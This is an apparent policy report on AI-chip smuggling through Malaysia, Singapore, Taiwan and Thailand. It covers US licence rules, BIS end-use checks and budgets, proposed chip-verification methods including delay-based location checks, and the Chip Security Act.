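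The permit rule also covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. In 2025 the authorities investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country to develop AI. They found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times. Using the servers in Malaysia did not count as an export under Malaysian law.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers have used the rule at least twice against large shipments. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers, worth RM52.9 million, in the airport's free trade zone. On 15 October they found 30 more there, worth about RM49.5 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The second shipment was due to fly from one Asian country to another through Malaysia without a permit. The paperwork for both shipments misdescribed the servers.

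Cargo in a Malaysian free trade zone has not formally entered the country's market, which makes such zones attractive to smugglers. MITI's guideline applies the permit rule there too, so Malaysia can stop a shipment even if no Malaysian company meant to use the goods.

The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, a plausible price for eight-chip machines, so the shipment may have contained around 240 chips. Officials have not named the chip model, the country of origin or the destination, so nobody outside the investigation can confirm that the servers were going to China. Customs had made no arrests when it announced the seizure on 28 October, though it had called in a Malaysian firm that helped arrange the shipment.

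Customs believes that one syndicate was behind five attempts, with seizures worth more than RM100 million. The June and October shipments alone were worth RM102.4 million, so the other three were probably much smaller. If customs is right, the syndicate tried again at the same airport after losing 72 servers in June. Customs caught both large shipments through physical inspections, because a firm that lies about its cargo does not submit an assessment form.

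### Malaysia's request for a list of importers

Malaysian officials say they lack the information to do more. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix by 18 November, but that Johari still wanted to see shipping documents before naming anyone. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the next day his deputy announced a review of past chip shipments under Malaysian law.

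On 1 December, Johari told parliament he had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how the United States could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

The complaint is reasonable, but the United States may not have had a full list either, because its export filing system does not normally record direct shipments from Taiwan. Nvidia and the server builders know their direct customers. Malaysian customs has import declarations, but the product codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary computers. Malaysia could build its own list by requiring a licence or notification for imports, but it has not done so, perhaps because this would add paperwork for one of its fastest-growing industries.

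### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for listed goods, and for unlisted goods that an exporter knows or suspects are meant for weapons of mass destruction. Ministers have said that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not tolerate companies using deception to evade them.

Prosecutors have therefore relied on the law against fraud. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison, for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The government said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. By June 2026 prosecutors had charged a fourth executive, the finance chief of a local technology firm, according to a headline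 in The Straits Times.

A fraud charge has practical advantages for prosecutors, who must show that the buyer lied to the supplier but do not have to prove that the chips reached China or that Singapore controls their export. But the charge requires that someone was deceived. If the supplier's own sales executive knew the real destination, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, the defendants can argue that nobody was. An importer that buys servers honestly and later decides to resell them may not have lied to anyone either.

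Singapore's investigators have also complained about a lack of information. Teoh reports that Singapore opened a probe into several companies, including Megaspeed, in 2025, and that the authorities "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts. This left Singapore with less evidence to use against a company on its own territory. US officials were already investigating Megaspeed and may have held back evidence to protect their own case.

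### Taiwan and Thailand

Taiwan has the strongest reasons of the four to cooperate. It regards China as a military threat, and its chip and server makers depend on American technology and customers. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and the government keeps a list of foreign companies under special restrictions. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list in June 2025.

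Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over B300 chips, but Taiwan can't enforce its controls beyond its own border without another country's help. According to a Straits Times headline, Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Japan. A Taiwanese officer checking such a shipment would see a Japanese buyer, so the sale would look like an ordinary one to a close partner.

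Thailand's main law is a 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. Like Malaysia's section 12, it lets officials act against unlisted goods, but it is hard to show that a commercial AI server is linked to such weapons. The United States brought the best-known prosecution over a smuggling route through Thailand. Thai authorities do not appear to have announced any seizure of AI servers comparable to Malaysia's.

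### The licence requirement for five countries

Because of weaknesses in local screening, BIS began requiring US licences on 19 November 2026 for sending advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. BIS says all five have an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

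The licence requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but the party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. Section 744.24 still requires a licence if the American company then rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese developers.

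American investigators can reach US companies more easily than foreign ones, but an American address is weak evidence that a company is honest. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from a company in El Monte, California, through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. Smugglers now have a reason to set up or buy a company with a real American headquarters. BIS could expose such a company by comparing the reports with what the company plausibly needs.

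The licence requirement should also produce much of the information Malaysia has asked for, because each application names the buyer. These details are normally confidential, so BIS would have to decide to share them. They would also leave out chips that arrived before November, and chips going to exempt American companies unless BIS shared those companies' reports too.

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences for these countries include import restrictions, more licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

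Such pressure has already changed Malaysia's behaviour. The permit rule of 2025 followed American demands. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, and by 1 December Malaysia had ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them. Three weeks earlier the trade minister had seen no credible evidence against Speedmatrix, one of the seven. An order against named companies is fairly easy to carry out, but it does not help Malaysia find the next front company. Officials who fear punishment may also be less willing to report how many chips have gone missing.

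### The first effects in Southeast Asia

Nvidia went further than the rule requires. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Dell and Super Micro told buyers in those four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The sources could not say whether the block was temporary or lasting, and Nvidia declined to comment.

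A temporary halt makes sense for a company that US authorities are already investigating. Nvidia risks a penalty if it ships to a buyer it has misjudged, but loses little by delivering late as long as customers elsewhere want the chips. The delay hurts customers in the region more. As the 90-day deadline for existing services approached, an executive at a cloud provider complained that "no one knows how to apply for this license."

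Banks had become cautious even before the rule came out. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. The deals stalled partly because of the Megaspeed scandal, so the licence requirement cannot explain all of the delay. Lenders have reason to wait, because a data centre that cannot get chips has nothing to rent out and may not be able to repay its loan.

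The Singaporean cloud company Aolani had planned to supply computing power to ByteDance. Two sources told the Financial Times that some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million. The plan was generally lawful before November, but the US government may count its disruption as a success.

### Whether diversion stops or moves

A country-based requirement works only if smugglers cannot easily use another country. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* describes how BIS had already tried this approach in October 2023, when it extended its chip licensing beyond China and Macau to more countries with security and diversion risks. The added countries included Gulf and Central Asian states but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The alleged front company in the Super Micro case was in Southeast Asia.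 Smugglers may have chosen the region because the 2023 rule did not cover these three countries, but its large ports and fast-growing data centre industry also made it a natural choice.

Something similar may now be happening in Europe. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 8 December 2026) reported that smugglers were looking for new routes there. Europe has many data centres that could plausibly order thousands of chips, and goods move between EU countries without customs checks. A front company in one member state could send servers to a warehouse in another and export them from a third, where officials have never dealt with the buyer. Every EU country would still have to enforce the EU's export controls, and the shipment to China would still break US law.

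The new requirement may still have reduced smuggling, even though smugglers have moved to Europe. Morales also describes a shortage of AI chips in China that could slow AI development there, which suggests that the old routes carried more than the new ones do so far. A smuggling group that changes countries must find a new front company, persuade a supplier to trust it and arrange new freight. These obstacles may not deter it for long, given that some buyers in China have paid double the original price. Three weeks of news reports cannot show whether the total flow has fallen. Better evidence would be a lasting rise in black-market prices in China without a matching rise in unexplained orders from other countries.

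BIS could keep adding countries as smuggling routes move, and the rule lets the Commerce Secretary do so quickly. Each addition would bring more honest buyers into the licensing system, whose reviewers already had a long backlog in 2025. It would also give American cloud companies a further advantage over local ones. A worldwide license requirement would leave smugglers no country without one to use, but BIS has already abandoned such a requirement, in the AI Diffusion Rule.

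The US government argues that the restrictions protect sensitive technology while still allowing legitimate sales, and BIS says it remains committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology. Malaysia's government accepts part of this argument. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari called the chips strategic assets and said the new rules would give investors "clear direction". He also asked US officials to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rules apply to data centres that serve third parties.

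Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set a limit on that cooperation. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The November rule, as BIS describes it, does not ban Chinese investment there. But a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia now has little prospect of getting advanced American chips, so the rule may keep out some of the investors Anwar wants to attract.

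## Checking where chips are after export

After a server leaves its seller, BIS finds out where it is mainly by sending someone to look, a visit it calls an end-use check. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is genuine before the export takes place. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised.

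### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure for arranging a check. The audit examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. A specialist proposes a check and a supervisor approves it. The specialist then tries to get the paperwork from the exporter, including the licence and its conditions, the export filing, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice and a description of the product.

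An export control officer, whom BIS has posted abroad, visits the buyer and compares these papers with the goods on site. BIS also sends pairs of agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. The officer recommends one of three ratings:

- Favourable: the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the rules.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation, such as diversion.
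- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found.

After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, so that its future licence applications get more scrutiny. An unfavourable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation. BIS can put a company it could not verify on its public Unverified List.

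BIS did not always take these steps. In one case, an officer found that a company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. BIS took almost two years to add one party to the watch list.

The auditors also found weaknesses in how BIS chose its targets. Eight specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most did not say that they used BIS's own targeting priorities. One looked at transactions 12 months old, and another at transactions up to five years old. A smuggler can move a server to China within days, so a visit a year later may show that it is gone but will rarely help recover it.

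BIS answered that almost 20 per cent of the Russia-related checks had a result other than favourable, and took this as evidence that the checks worked. Of the 676 checks, 38 were unfavourable and 94 were unverified, so most of that 20 per cent were checks that officers could not complete. Incomplete checks are still useful warnings, but they do not show how often BIS would detect a diversion.

### What host countries allow

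American officers have no right to enter a foreign company's premises. BIS notifies the host government, the company or both before a visit, and its officers arrange the details through the US embassy. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials take part, under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004.

BIS has more power over future sales than over access to chips already exported. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List. This puts pressure on companies that want more American goods, but little on a front company that already has its servers.

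Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. BIS could reduce the problem by making short-notice visits a condition of a licence, but the host government would still have to tolerate them.

### Officers, checks and money

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year across all the products it controls. It then had 11 export control officers in ten locations. By June 2025 it had 12 officers, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

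BIS's funding has grown since. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, put the enforcement budget for fiscal year 2025 at $87 million. He told Congress that his resources were "spread thin". Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave later figures in the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*. The agency-wide totals come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

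| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Of which enforcement | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million | 12 |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 65 |

The 2026 count of officials may include posts that BIS has not yet filled, and Kessler's category may include a few officials who are not export control officers.

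Congress had not yet granted the $450 million when Kessler defended the request in July 2026, and it may not grant the full amount. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and a House committee's bill offered all of it, but BIS received $235 million, which gave it about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. Roll Call reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. However, Kessler's largest examples were penalties for exporting chipmaking equipment and design software, which are little evidence of whether more inspections would find missing AI chips.

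BIS's capacity to check chips looks very small compared with the number of chips abroad. If a little over a quarter of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are outside the United States, each of the 25 officials has about 200,000 to check, in addition to aircraft parts, machine tools and all other exports they cover.

But an officer visits buildings, and one building can hold thousands of chips. At the 2022–23 rate, each officer could do roughly 130 checks a year, enough to visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects once. Even a small inspectorate could therefore check large, known data centres. Resellers, warehouses and companies that exist for only a few months are much harder to check.

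BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal year 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That was 0.0097 per cent of almost 1.8 million exports. The percentage makes the checks look scarcer than they are, because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection, an objection BIS made to a similar comparison in the Russia audit. Even so, 174 visits a year for all products is not many for a country to which BIS has since approved the sale of almost 880,000 AI chips.

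BIS did not complete all the checks it selected. Of 642 verifications over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Managers did not know until the auditors told them, because the system cannot send reminders. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring but rejected the finding that its enforcement in China had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

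### Paper trails, visits, video and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. The table includes their ratings for effectiveness and access.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Staff time, partly automatable | Forged papers and resales |
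| Site visits | High | Invasive | Travel and skilled inspectors | Staged sites |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Secure cameras | Faked video |
| Guided video tours | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time at both ends | Faked video |
| Returning chips on request | High | Relatively invasive | Registry, storage and spare chips | Swapped identifiers |
| Delay-based location checks | High | Not invasive | Firmware and a server network | Chips that are offline or in transit |

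In document tracing, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows the paperwork for each from the manufacturer to the data centre. The licence, invoice and end-use statement should match the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities work in a similar way. Because the paperwork is hard to follow after a resale, Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

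On a site visit, an inspector checks the paperwork against the machines. The inspector gets a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance, then asks to see a random sample of the servers. Suppose 100 of a buyer's 1,000 servers have gone to China. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one missing server (1 − 0.9^30). If only ten have gone, the chance is about 26 per cent. A small sample is therefore good at catching large-scale diversion, provided the serial numbers come from the seller's records and not the buyer's.

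Serial-number stickers are easy to copy, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works. A stronger test would be to have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. Inspectors should also confirm the identity of the people showing them round. Even careful inspectors can only check the sites they know about. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected declared facilities but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

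Video is cheaper. Fixed cameras could watch the racks continuously. Each would be in view of another, so that tampering would be recorded, and would have a built-in certificate showing which camera sent the footage. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera around while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live. Software that generates convincing video in real time is a growing problem for both methods, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners so that a cheat would have to fake the video and the scans at the same time.

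Under one unusual proposal, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would examine the chips and return them. An owner that failed to deliver them would face an investigation.

BIS would first need a central register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica. The deadline may also be too long. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could in principle return a chip in time. Requiring a courier such as DHL or FedEx to collect the chip from the approved site would make this harder, and the smuggler would still have to find that particular chip in a customer's data centre.

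Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be nine a year at a site with 2,000 chips. Asking a site of 2,000 to return two or three chips would add little to this work. Asking for 30, enough to test that one site reliably, would more than triple it. Returns are therefore better suited to checking a large population of chips than to examining one buyer closely.

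### Working out a chip's location from delay

Delay-based location checks need no visitor. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip from request to reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer against someone determined to cheat, because microwave links and newer hollow-core fibres carry signals at close to the full speed of light.

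Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or it may be nearby on a congested network whose cables take an indirect route. A delay of 60 milliseconds allows for a distance of up to 9,000 km, which includes both Johor and Hong Kong. The landmark server can send many messages and keep the fastest result, since congestion only adds time. If every reply is still slow, someone has to investigate another way. A workable rule would therefore require the owner to produce a fast reply,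 rather than require the government to prove from a slow one that the chip has moved.

The chip also has to prove its identity. Otherwise, any cheap computer in Johor could answer in its place. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The landmark server sends a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its key, and the server checks the signature. A computer in Johor could forward the number to the real chip in Hong Kong, but the reply would arrive too late. However, if a smuggler extracted the key, the computer in Johor could sign the number itself and pass the check.

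The time the chip spends signing also counts as delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance, so signing has to be quick. The added distance matters little in Malaysia, which is far from China, but it matters a great deal near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so even a one-millisecond reply to a landmark server there would not prove which side the chip was on.

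Avellar and Grunewald describe other ways to cheat. Some location systems estimate a position from the delays to several landmark servers, and an owner could distort the estimate by sending some replies along a longer route. If a system assumes normal internet speeds, an owner with private high-speed cables could appear closer than they are. Anyone who took control of a landmark server could report false times. More landmark servers near risky countries would help, as would a register of where each chip should be.

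Checking location with landmark servers would cost little compared with using inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper estimate for running them is about a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget, and the proposal assumes that chip makers would run the network. But a chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected, so the method would not detect a diversion from a freight terminal or warehouse until the chip failed to appear at its destination.

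### Trials and Nvidia's own software

Researchers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites this demonstration in arguing for a legal requirement. The demonstration shows that the check can work on an existing chip without new hardware, but a test on a few cooperative machines does not show how the method would perform across thousands of networks or against an owner trying to defeat it.

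Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software on the same principle, using the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald report that it is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it out, though an honest data centre might use it to reassure its suppliers. It could still be useful if sellers required it for large orders.

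The industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review about technical discussions with Nvidia's representatives. He said they had responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster cosponsors the tracking bill, but his account fits with the software Nvidia is already building.

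### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill's main provisions would require advanced AI chips to have location verification, chip makers to report possible diversion, and the Commerce Department to study further methods.

The bill does not insist on delay-based checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts several alternatives:

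- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certifications by a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiaries, that it still has all the chips, if it keeps them under continuous and secure control;
- location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether chips have been diverted, as far as practicable. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long and that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would let an owner prepare for them. Both criticisms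 are reasonable, but the Commerce Secretary could choose unannounced visits and act before the deadline, so the strength of the requirement will depend largely on those choices.

Huizenga (2026) offered a more cautious text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them.

Supporters turned to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relays that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December.

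A senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as part of the package. The act was still a bill on 9 December, and neither account makes clear whether its tracking provisions follow the March text or the more cautious June text.

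### Objections to tracking

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on these chips, including those of US allies. Any firmware that answers outside messages does give attackers another target, and a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Engineers can limit the first risk by restricting the location software to signing a number and connecting it as little as possible to the rest of the chip. The second risk depends on how well the chip makers and BIS protect the records.

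Critics also fear that a tracking feature could become a way to switch chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the provision it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a set area). This prevents the Commerce Secretary from using the act to demand such a mechanism, but it would not obviously stop a chip maker from adding one voluntarily.

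Foreign buyers may distrust the chips whatever the bill says. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia answered with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The H20 had no mandatory tracking and the bill was only a proposal, so dropping the bill might not satisfy Beijing, which also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Losing the confidence of buyers in Europe or the Gulf would be more serious. A public specification that outside experts could test would probably reassure them more than a promise from Nvidia.

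The most practical objection is that a smuggler can keep chips off the internet or block the messages from the landmark servers, since running a large model does not require a connection to Nvidia. Supporters can reply that a failure to respond is itself useful evidence. If 500 chips that a Malaysian company bought in March have not responded by June, BIS knows which company to visit and can tell suppliers to hold its next order. The chips would still work in China, but the smuggler would need a new front company to buy more.

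Honest owners also have chips that do not report in. Some keep spares in boxes, wait months for electricity or isolate their servers for security. A smuggler could give the same explanations. A rule could set a deadline for switching chips on after delivery and require a site visit for chips that have to stay offline. Inspectors would then have far fewer buyers to check. Older chips already abroad would need a firmware update, and whoever has the smuggled ones would not install it.

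### Accredited private auditors

Some cases would still require a visit even with location checks and video. Avellar and Grunewald would give much of this work to the accredited auditors they also propose for sellers' customer checks and cloud capacity. These auditors could inspect data centres and direct video tours. They would report through an online system to BIS, which would decide which discrepancies to investigate.

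After a site inspection, the auditor would report how many chips were there and what did not match the records, and would include photographs marked with the time and place. The results would go into the site's compliance record and could affect its next licence.

The number of private inspectors could grow with the number of chips, because Congress would not have to fund each post. Private inspectors might also get into some buildings more easily than officials, because a buyer can agree to inspections in its purchase contract. Private inspection would work less well in China, where the authorities raided the Beijing office of the American due diligence firm Mintz Group in 2023 and detained five of its employees.

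If a data centre or seller chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has reason to be lenient to keep its client. The client also has reason to choose a lenient auditor, like the "friendly" one alleged in the Super Micro case. BIS could assign auditors, repeat a random sample of their inspections and withdraw accreditation from those that miss too much. These safeguards would all need government staff, but far fewer than BIS would need to inspect every site.
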